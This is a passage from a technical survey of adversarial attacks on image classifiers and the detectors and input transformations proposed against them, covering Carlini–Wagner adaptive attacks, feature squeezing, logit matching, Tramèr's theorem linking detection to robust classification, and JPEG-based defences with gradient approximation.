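Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to calculating U from the network's probabilities instead of its logits. This leaves no good value of c, the same problem they had with the probability-based losses they tried in 2016.

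So they stopped trying to minimise U. If the network gives nearly the same answer whichever units are missing, U is small anyway. They drew K random dropout settings, froze each one to get K ordinary networks, and added up the margin losses of these networks:

ℓ′(x′) = Σ ℓⱼ(x′), summed over j = 1, …, K

Each ℓⱼ is the margin loss from the original attack, computed on the logits of frozen network j. Suppose there are three networks and the target is cat. Cat trails its strongest rival by 3 logits in the first network and by 1 in the second, and leads by 2 in the third. With κ = 0 the losses are 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 4. The search then works only on the first two networks, because the third already classifies the input as cat.

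The attacker cannot try every dropout setting. Feinman and colleagues switch off each unit with a probability of one half, so a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. For the attack to work, an image that fools the network under enough of these settings must also fool it under most of the others. In their slides, Carlini and Wagner describe this as minimising the expected loss, which is expectation over transformation applied to a random network.

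Agreement on the label is not quite enough to evade the detector. If half the passes assign cat a probability of 95% and the other half assign it 55%, every pass classifies the image as a cat, but U is 0.08, four times the threshold of 0.02 used on MNIST. The target class has to lead by a comfortable margin in most of the networks. The new attack apparently achieved this, since it fooled the defence 98% of the time and its adversarial examples had lower uncertainty, on average, than the original images. The mean distortion on MNIST was 3.68.

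### The blur as another layer

Carlini and Wagner needed no new loss to attack Li and Li's 3×3 mean blur. Averaging nine neighbouring pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with nine fixed weights of 1/9, so they put this layer in front of the network and ran their usual attack on the combined model.

When the attacker included the blur in the gradient, the mean distortion did not increase. In the oblivious test, where the attacker did not know about the blur, the examples had needed three times as much distortion to survive it, so knowing about the blur removed its entire benefit. The blur cancels changes that go up in one pixel and down in the next, but if an attacker raises all nine pixels being averaged by 0.03, their mean also rises by 0.03. With the blur included in the gradient, the search favours smooth changes of this kind.

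### How much distortion the attacks needed

The table shows the mean L2 distortion with and without each defence. The percentages follow from the distortions.

| Defence | Dataset | Undefended | Defended | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate binary classifier (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
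| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| 3×3 mean blur (Li and Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |
| Detector on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | — | 1.1 | about fivefold |

Carlini and Wagner record no increase for the two defences based on the image's principal components, for Li and Li's cascade, for the batch test, or for kernel density on CIFAR-10.

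The dropout figure for CIFAR-10 is uncertain because one version of the paper gives the fivefold increase to 1.1 and another gives an increase of only 95%. A fivefold increase also implies an undefended distortion of about 0.22 rather than 0.169, so the baseline was probably a different network. Either way, dropout increased the distortion needed on CIFAR-10 more than any other method did. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner describe dropout's distortion of 3.68 as the largest, although their figure for kernel density is slightly larger.

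Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only method they did not completely break, yet they also write that all ten can be defeated. These can both be true, because an attack that succeeds 98% of the time defeats the detector even if it has to change the image more. The extra distortion offers protection only if people can see it. A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about five brightness steps, and Carlini and Wagner found the results indistinguishable from the originals. On MNIST, a distortion of 3.68 corresponds to about 33 steps, and some of the changes are visible.

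Later work gives less reason to trust uncertainty as a warning sign. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested dropout and three more elaborate methods of estimating a network's uncertainty, on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They rejected images whose averaged prediction was too uncertain. All four methods failed to detect adversarial examples, even when the attack was designed only to reduce the classifier's accuracy and not to lower the uncertainty. They used PGD attacks instead of searching for the smallest change, and measured uncertainty differently from Feinman, so they did not retest the same detector. But their result fits the earlier finding that examples pushed well past the decision boundary tend to look certain.

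The evidence is also uneven across the ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner built no adaptive attack against the batch test or the cascade, because the oblivious attack had already evaded both. The cascade result is less certain, since they used a different rejection rule from the one Li and Li described. An adaptive attack on the cascade would probably work, because each stage is a linear classifier on mostly differentiable statistics. Their version of Metzen's detector was also hard to train and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images. A better-trained version might have raised the attack's distortion by more than 34%.

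### Attacks without the detector's parameters

To test Grosse's defence against a limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half and trained one defended network on each half. They then used full knowledge of one network to generate high-confidence adversarial examples against it, and tested those examples on the other. The examples succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3.

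Nearly all of the increase over the 2.26 needed with full knowledge came from the attacker not knowing the network. An attacker who has to use a substitute needs more distortion even when the network is undefended. In the same experiment without the extra class, 98% of the examples transferred with a mean distortion of 5.1, and the defence raised that distortion by only 4%. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's detector.

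The attacker had access to the real classifier but not to Metzen's detector, and so made adversarial examples against a substitute detector. Even low-confidence examples evaded the real detector 84% of the time. High-confidence examples evaded it 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion, and still looked the same as the originals.

The defender can keep little about the kernel density detector secret, because it only compares an image with training images of the same class. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had the remaining 5%, the attack worked just as well and needed no additional distortion. The density estimates from the two sets were evidently close enough that an image that passed as natural under one also passed under the other.

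The attack on dropout was designed to work without knowing which units would be off. When Carlini and Wagner used it on a network trained on different data, 90% of the examples transferred. They raised this to 98% by increasing the mean distortion from 3.68 to 4.23. The higher distortion is still less than the 5.1 needed to transfer examples between undefended networks in the experiment on Grosse's defence. The networks differ, so this comparison does not show that dropout made the attack easier. Summing the loss over many networks may be a better way to produce examples that transfer, in which case 5.1 overstates the distortion an undefended network would require.

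Carlini and Wagner conclude that a secure defence will have to eliminate transferability. Transferability is a serious obstacle for a randomised detector, because an attacker who can fool networks he has never seen can also fool random settings he cannot predict. They suggest that randomisation might work if somebody found a way to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

### Intrinsic properties and what the failures leave open

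Most of the ten methods rely on the claim that adversarial examples have some property that natural images lack, such as large values in the later principal components, low density or high uncertainty. A single attack that produces adversarial examples without that property refutes the claim, and Carlini and Wagner produced such examples for all three of these properties. They conclude that the differences were not intrinsic to adversarial examples, and that detection is much harder than researchers had thought. In their slides, they advise separating the artefacts of one attack from intrinsic properties.

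The argument covers one property at a time, so it cannot rule out that an untested property distinguishes adversarial examples from normal images. Adversarial examples always differ from correctly classified images in that the classifier's label is wrong, so anyone who already knew the correct label could detect every one. The ten failures show that several easily computed substitutes for knowing the correct label do not work, but a working substitute could still exist.

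The experiments also covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner left out ImageNet because they considered it strictly harder to defend. Flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can be enough to change an ImageNet label, while CIFAR-10 requires changes about three times as large and MNIST about ten times as large. Their inference is reasonable for undefended classifiers, but they did not test whether larger images could make adversarial examples easier to detect.

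Carlini and Wagner trained the detectors on examples made against the undefended classifier, so the detectors never learned from images designed to evade them. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training on such images, which is adversarial training for the detector. The ten failures do not show whether this works, because a detector trained this way may have learned to respond to different features.

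A defence can also be proved robust if the limits on the attacker are tight enough. For images, Feng and colleagues note that existing guarantees hold only for much smaller perturbations than the usual benchmarks allow. In *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018), Carlini breaks 14 defences, including these ten, and then builds a malware classifier that provably withstands an attacker who can add behaviour to a program but cannot change what it already does. The classifier is monotonic, so adding behaviour can never make a program look less suspicious.

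This guarantee lowers the detection rate, and the classifier detects only 33% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate of an ordinary network that Carlini tested fell below 10% once the attacker added three harmless file accesses to each program. The same construction would not protect an image classifier, because an attacker can make any pixel lighter or darker.

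## Later detectors and the theoretical limit on detection

Most of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 look for unusual values in an image or in the network's response to it. Other detectors change the image slightly, or attack it again, and check how the classifier's answer changes. These detectors rely on examples from standard attacks often reacting differently to such changes than ordinary images do.

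### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on the original image and on simplified copies of it. One kind of copy has fewer colour levels, and another has the median of the neighbouring values in place of each pixel. For each copy, the detector compares the two lists of class probabilities:

score = Σ | pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(copy) |, summed over all classes i

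The score lies between 0 and 2. If the model gives an ordinary image 90% truck and 10% car, and gives its copy 80% truck and 20% car, the score is 0.2. If it gives an adversarial example 95% cat and 5% truck, and gives its copy 10% cat and 90% truck, the score is 1.7. The detector takes the highest score over all copies and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold. In a follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same researchers reported a detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against Carlini–Wagner attacks.

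In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded the detector using standard attacks that were not designed for it. They only raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class has to lead. Untargeted Carlini–Wagner examples evaded the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time at κ = 10, the value in the original experiments, and 96% of the time at κ = 50. The mean L2 distortion rose from 0.274 to 1.416. Examples made with a higher κ lie further inside the wrong class, so squeezing no longer restores the correct label.

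In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues had already designed an attack for this detector. Rounding the colours gives no useful gradient, so they left that step out of the gradient calculation. Their search followed the classifier's gradients on the original image and on the median-filtered copy, and they checked each candidate against the full detector. They found an adversarial example for every image they attacked, with a mean distortion of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 examples had a mean score of 0.168, lower than the mean of 0.225 for the original images.

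Even these distortions are probably higher than necessary. Against colour reduction alone, He and colleagues needed a distortion of 0.945 on CIFAR-10, which is more than they needed against the complete detector. An optimal attack should not need more, because an image that passes the complete detector will normally keep its wrong label after colour reduction. On MNIST, Sharma and Chen evaded the detector 97% of the time with a mean distortion of 3.80, using a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. The two experiments are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that an attack designed for a defence can be weaker than a well-tuned standard one.

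He and colleagues also tested whether several weak detectors make a strong one. They combined the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of the three did. To attack the combination, they put the highest of the three detector scores into Carlini and Wagner's function G. The distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see. It stayed small partly because many examples evade more than one detector. Examples made against Gong's detector also evaded Feinman's 96% of the time, and those made against Metzen's evaded Gong's 51% of the time. Those made against Feinman's evaded Gong's only 21% of the time and Metzen's 18%.

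### Comparing logits with and without noise

*The Odds are Odd*, a detector that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed in 2019, adds random noise to the image and compares the logits before and after. Tramèr and colleagues included it in their 2020 study of thirteen defences. Let p be the class that the classifier predicts for image x, i any other class, and δ the noise. The detector computes

[ average over δ of Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₚ(x + δ) ] + [ Zₚ(x) − Zᵢ(x) ]

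The first bracket is the noise term, which is large if class i tends to overtake the predicted class when noise is added. The second is the confidence term, the predicted class's lead over class i on the image without noise. Their sum is how much of that lead the predicted class loses to noise. The detector rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any class i. The table gives an example with invented values.

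| Image | Confidence term | Noise term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 4 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD example | 25 | −15 | 10 |
| Carlini–Wagner example | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it ends with an abnormally high confidence term. The Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the boundary between two classes, so its confidence term is tiny, but its noise term is large because a little noise is enough to restore the original label. A threshold of 1 would detect both attacks.

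Roth and colleagues also tested PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over the noise lowers the noise term, but the attack rarely succeeded because it still raises the confidence term. To succeed, an attacker needs an example that is about as resistant to noise as an ordinary image and that the model classifies with no more confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues obtained such examples by logit matching. They chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimise

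‖ Z(x′) − Z(xₜ) ‖²

Suppose an ordinary picture of a cat has logits of 6 for cat, 2 for truck and 1 for car. The attack changes a picture of a truck until its logits are close to these values. A cat logit of 25 would be a failure here, although it would be a success for PGD. Because all the logits resemble those of a real cat picture, the confidence term is ordinary too.

Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Logit matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial examples when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten. More types of noise made detection worse because each additional test can raise false alarms, so the defender has to make every test more lenient to keep the false positive rate fixed. Tramèr and colleagues then also averaged the matching loss over random noise,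 and the detection rate fell to 0%. This is below the false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to reject an ordinary image than an adversarial one.

The failed attack and the successful one both used EOT but differed in the quantity they averaged. Logit matching may not work as well on an adversarially trained classifier, because its logits are much harder to move to those of another class. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

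### Measuring how hard an image is to attack

Hu, Yu and colleagues proposed a related detector in 2019 under the title *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*. It accepts an image only if two conditions hold:

- The classifier's probabilities change little when random noise is added to the image.
- An attack can change the image's label within a certain number of steps.

The second condition requires an image to be vulnerable to attack because ordinary images are, whereas a very confident adversarial example may lie so far inside the wrong class that a second attack takes unusually long. An adversarial example near the boundary meets the second condition but fails the first. Hu and colleagues relied on no adversarial example meeting both.

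They tested this with a four-term loss, which is hard to optimise because progress on one term can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues also found that the PGD code used in the test left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the classifier is confident. The detector used the same code to count attack steps, so its count was a poor measure of the distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

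Their own attack does not combine any losses. It runs 100 steps of PGD to find a high-confidence adversarial example x′ and then looks along the straight line between x′ and the original image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The image is the original at α = 0 and the confident example, x′, at α = 1. Every image in between is at least as close to the original as x′ is, so the attack cannot exceed its distortion limit. Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image and sometimes failed because only a value below 0.0001 would have worked.

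A binary search is faster and more precise. It begins at α = 0.5. If that image resists noise but takes too many steps to attack, it is too far inside the wrong class, and the search moves towards the original, to 0.25. If the image at 0.25 is too sensitive to noise, the search moves back to 0.375. Fourteen halvings locate α to within 0.0001. If an image fails both tests, the attacker starts again with a new x′. The paper prints the two updates the other way round, which would move a misclassified image further from where it needs to be. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

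Other detectors use only one side of this idea. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a method called attack as defence, which attacks each input again and treats unusually little effort to succeed as a sign of tampering. Another method, Attackdist, measures the size of the second perturbation and assumes that the first attacker made close to the smallest possible change. An attacker can violate that assumption by using more distortion.

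Morimoto and colleagues use a second attack to recover the correct label after another detector has flagged an image. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should not just discard a suspicious picture of a stop sign. Their method perturbs the image until its label changes, then adopts the new label. They concede that it works less well on examples far from the decision boundary, which an attacker who knows about the method would naturally choose.

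### Detectors with adversarial training

Asymmetrical adversarial training, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2020, withstood attacks better. It trains one detector for each class. The truck detector, for example, learns to give high scores to ordinary trucks and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has perturbed them to raise the score. Yin and colleagues built two systems from these detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative system works without a separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

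Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks because it was simple and Yin and colleagues had designed an adaptive attack for it. But that attack's loss function was flawed. Against the integrated system, once the classifier gave a wrong label, the attack raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier labelled an image "cat" while the dog detector had the highest score, the attack raised the dog detector's score, although only the cat detector could accept the image. Against the generative system, the attack could raise every detector's score by the same amount without changing the label.

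Against the integrated system, Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class, changed the classifier's label to that class, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. At an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A similar attack on the generative system reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

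These are still upper bounds, but probably fairly close ones. Doubling the number of steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the detectors showed no sign of gradient masking, so some of the robustness seems to be real. However, 37% is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves, so the generative system's ability to reject images gives it no advantage. Tramèr and colleagues suspect a gap in the training, which teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to resist perturbations but does not teach the detector for the correct class to keep its score high on a perturbed image.

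*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* proposes an adversarially trained detector, which could have a similar gap. Such a detector needs to be tested with a different attack from the one used in training, because a weak training attack can leave gaps that an attack with a better loss will exploit.

### Orthogonal gradients against four detectors

Most adaptive attacks described so far used a loss or a search designed for one detector. Bryniarski and colleagues applied their two more general attacks to four previously unbroken detectors. The selective attack targets either the classifier or the detector at each step, and the orthogonal attack also removes the part of the step that would affect the other.

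The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that an attack is likely to find, then checks the network's inner activations for traces of them. Dense layer analysis trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's inner activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform to the image. The steganalysis detector uses statistics about neighbouring pixels that researchers developed to find messages hidden in pictures.

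The table gives success rates for targeted attacks, which had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label and evade the detector. The developers' figures are the highest rates they reported, and the other columns give rates for the orthogonal attack.

| Detector | Dataset | Developers' tests, limit 0.01 | Limit 0.01, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 5% false positives | Limit 0.031, 50% false positives |
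|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 37% | 100% | 72% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the customary perturbation limit of about 0.031, the attack always succeeded when the detector rejected 5% of ordinary images. Even if the detector had rejected half of ordinary images, it would have stopped only 2% to 38% of the attacks. Oblivious tests reveal little, as the honeypot defence shows. Its detector had an almost perfect AUROC of 99.4% against the one-step fast gradient sign method.

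Neither attack was always better. At the smaller limit, the selective attack evaded dense layer analysis 83% of the time, more than twice as often as the orthogonal attack, so testing only the orthogonal attack would have overestimated that detector's robustness. The steganalysis result needs some caution because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original detector's final classifier with a small neural network. They showed that the pixel statistics are not a reliable sign of an attack, but they did not test the exact system that the developers proposed. They also advise against applying their method to new defences without adapting it.

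### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than finding its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. His theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

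- It gives x itself the correct label.
- For every image within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a system that simply rejects everything. The theorem states that if such a system is robust on a certain share of images at distance ε, then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on at least the same share at distance ε/2. This classifier handles an image x̂ as follows:

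1. It runs the detector system on x̂ and uses the label if the system gives one.
2. If the system rejects x̂, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and uses the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

To see why this works, suppose the detector system is robust on an image x, and an attacker changes x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search for an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂ must succeed, because x is such an image. The search may find a different image x′, but x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂ and so, by the triangle inequality, at most ε from x. The system's label for x′ is therefore also correct, so the classifier is right in both cases.

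If a detector system is robust for 90% of images at a limit of 8/255, the new classifier is robust for at least 90% of them at a limit of 4/255. For example, an attacker limited to four brightness steps can raise a pixel from 100 to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, all within the eight steps of the original value that the detector system can handle.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

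Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector system robust at ε. The system accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it. If it accepts an image x̂ that was altered by at most ε, the point halfway between x̂ and the original must have the same label as x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is robust, so the label is correct. The system also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is not robust, so a classifier with a robust accuracy of 75% would give a system that rejects or mislabels 25% of ordinary images.

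### What the theorem can and cannot rule out

The classifier in the theorem may be impossible to run in practice. At a limit of 4/255, each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, so a complete search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images. Gradient descent can be faster but may miss the required image. The theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient robust detector, even if nobody can build an equally efficient robust classifier.

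The result is more useful for judging whether a claim is plausible. In 2021, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255. A claim of 90% for a detector system at 8/255 implied that a classifier could score well above 79% at 4/255, even if very slowly. Tramèr argues that this should be surprising because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, and the difficulty is achieving this on new ones. The classifier built from the detector needs no more training data than the detector and uses its extra computation only when it classifies an image. Nobody had found a way to use such computation to improve robustness, though Tramèr says he does not know whether it is possible. For some artificial problems, researchers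 have proved that robust classification requires infeasible amounts of computation.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where the developers had not reported robust accuracy, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. This can underestimate robust accuracy, because one image may count towards more than one kind of error. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a better classifier than any then available. The table shows some of the results.

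| Detector | Dataset and limit | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

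Many of the claims come from tests against a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of worst-case performance. A claim to detect only those particular attacks does not imply a breakthrough in classification, so the check applies only when developers present the results as evidence of general robustness.

One of the 14 was by Raghuram and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that their detector worked on MNIST against adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9. This could not be true, because 8.9 is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8 and stay within the limit, and no detector can recognise a real 8 as tampered with. Their adaptive attack must therefore have been far from the worst case.

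The check can help identify suspicious results before anyone has found an attack, but a detector that passes still needs an adaptive test. *The Odds are Odd* passed with a claimed 66%, well below the best classifier's 79%, even though logit matching had already evaded its detector completely.

The comparison should also use current results for classifiers. A claim of more than 75.28% robust accuracy for a detector system on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would now imply a more robust classifier at 8/255 than the best entry on RobustBench. The theorem does not support this comparison for adversarial patches, where the attacker can change one region of the image arbitrarily, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

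For defences with a mathematical proof of robustness, the results match the theorem closely. One classifier on CIFAR-10 had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A detector system that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector system is also efficient enough to run, so the ability to reject images had a practical benefit in this case, giving nearly the same accuracy at about twice the distortion.

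## JPEG compression and other fixed image transformations

An input-transformation defence raises no false alarms, unlike a detector, but transforming the image can itself cause classification errors. JPEG compression was an early candidate because it discards details that people hardly notice, and ordinary image software already includes it.

### How JPEG works

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe JPEG as a series of steps that an attacker can reproduce:

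1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder turns the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. People see fine detail better in brightness than in colour, so the encoder averages the colour values over squares of 2×2 pixels.
2. **Blocks.** It divides the brightness channel and both colour channels into blocks of 8×8 values.
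3. **Cosine transform.** It rewrites each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform patch to very fine stripes and checks. The 64 weights are called coefficients. This step loses almost no information.
4. **Quantisation.** It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the earlier steps.

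JPEG decodes a coefficient C with step size s as s · round(C/s). At quality 50, the brightness table has step sizes of 10 to 16 for the broadest patterns and about 100 for the finest. Quality 75 halves these steps and quality 25 doubles them. Fine patterns usually have small coefficients, so most of these round to zero.

### Why JPEG was expected to remove adversarial noise

In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) started from the fact that most image training datasets consist of JPEG files. A network trained on them has seen only images that JPEG can produce, and an adversarial change almost certainly takes an image outside that set. Compressing the image again might return it to that set and remove the change.

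They tested this on ImageNet by attacking the OverFeat network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and compressing the adversarial examples at quality 75. Changes of 1/255 lowered the average probability the network gave its original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. With changes of 5/255 or 10/255, compression made almost no difference.

Dziugaite and colleagues also took the change that JPEG made to each adversarial example, shuffled it among the pixels and added it to the example in place of compression. This did not help at all, so the benefit of JPEG depends on the structure of the change, not just its size.

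The step sizes may explain why only small changes disappear. If an attack raises or lowers every pixel's brightness by one level in a noise-like pattern, each coefficient typically changes by about 1. At quality 75, the finest patterns have step sizes of around 50, so rounding usually erases the noise in them. Changes of ten levels move each coefficient by about 10, which is more than the step sizes of 5 to 8 for the broadest patterns, so some of the noise survives.

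Rounding can also make a change larger. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 14 decodes to 10 and one of 16 decodes to 20, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 10. A change from 6 to 14 has no effect, because both values decode to 10. An attacker who knows the step sizes can therefore exploit the rounding by pushing coefficients near a boundary just across it.

### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

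Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG at quality 75 and four other transformations on ImageNet.

Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random 90×90-pixel crops from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. Bit-depth reduction keeps 3 bits per value, which gives 8 levels instead of 256. If the levels are evenly spaced, values of 100 and 104 both become 109, which erases the difference. But 90 becomes 73 while 92 becomes 109, so rounding can also enlarge a difference.

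Total-variance minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and looks for a smooth image z that agrees with the remaining ones. It minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

Here x is the input, and M is 1 for the pixels the defence keeps and 0 for the others. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. λ controls how much smoothness counts, and Guo and colleagues set it to 0.03. Their printed formula applies the first term to the dropped pixels, presumably by mistake, but this makes little difference when the defence drops half of the pixels.

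Image quilting rebuilds an image from a database of one million 5×5 patches taken from unaltered photographs. It finds a similar patch for each part of the image and joins overlapping patches along cuts that hide the seams. The attacker has not altered any pixel in the result but can still influence which patches the defence selects.

JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction always give the same output for the same image, while cropping and total-variance minimisation are random. Quilting is random only if it chooses among several similar patches. Guo and colleagues used the single nearest patch in their first two experiments and a random one of the ten nearest in the others.

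### The reported accuracies

Guo and colleagues measured distortion as the L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a distortion of 0.06 means that pixel values typically change by 0.03, or about eight brightness steps.

An ordinary ResNet-50 network classified 76% of ordinary images correctly. It classified 40–60% of adversarial examples correctly after random cropping, and 30–40% after total-variance minimisation or quilting. Training on transformed images improved accuracy considerably, at least against examples made for the ordinary network. The best combination used cropping, total-variance minimisation, quilting and a different network, and its accuracy was about 71% against all four attacks.

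In a harder test, the attacker had access to the network trained on transformed images but did not know about the transformation. The table shows accuracy at a distortion of 0.06. The comparison model, from an earlier study, was trained on one-step adversarial examples made against several networks.

| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Iterative fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
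|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total-variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Adversarially trained comparison | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

JPEG and bit-depth reduction did poorly in this test. Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable, so that an attacker cannot calculate a gradient through it. They considered a median filter weak because an attacker can calculate its gradient. But none of the attackers in this test knew about the transformation, so the results provide little evidence of how well it would work against one who did.

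### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that the design of the defence itself causes. They describe three causes:

- The defence contains a step such as rounding, whose gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence is random, so the gradient for one random draw may not suit the next.
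- The defence runs a long chain of calculations, through which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Rounding shows how the masking works. Let g be the transformation and f the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L for the correct label y is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

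The matrix J(x) describes how each output of g responds to a small change in each input. If g rounds its input, J(x) is zero except exactly on a boundary between two levels, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The product is then zero too, so PGD leaves the image unchanged and the defence appears to work.

### Replacing the gradient of the transformation

Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its slope is 0 at almost every point, but its average slope over a longer distance is 1. With a step size of 10, for example, raising a coefficient from 0 to 100 also raises the decoded value from 0 to 100. More generally, a defence that preserves the content of an image has to return something close to its input, so g(x) ≈ x.

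Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) makes use of this. In its simplest form, it replaces J(x) with the identity matrix, which gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

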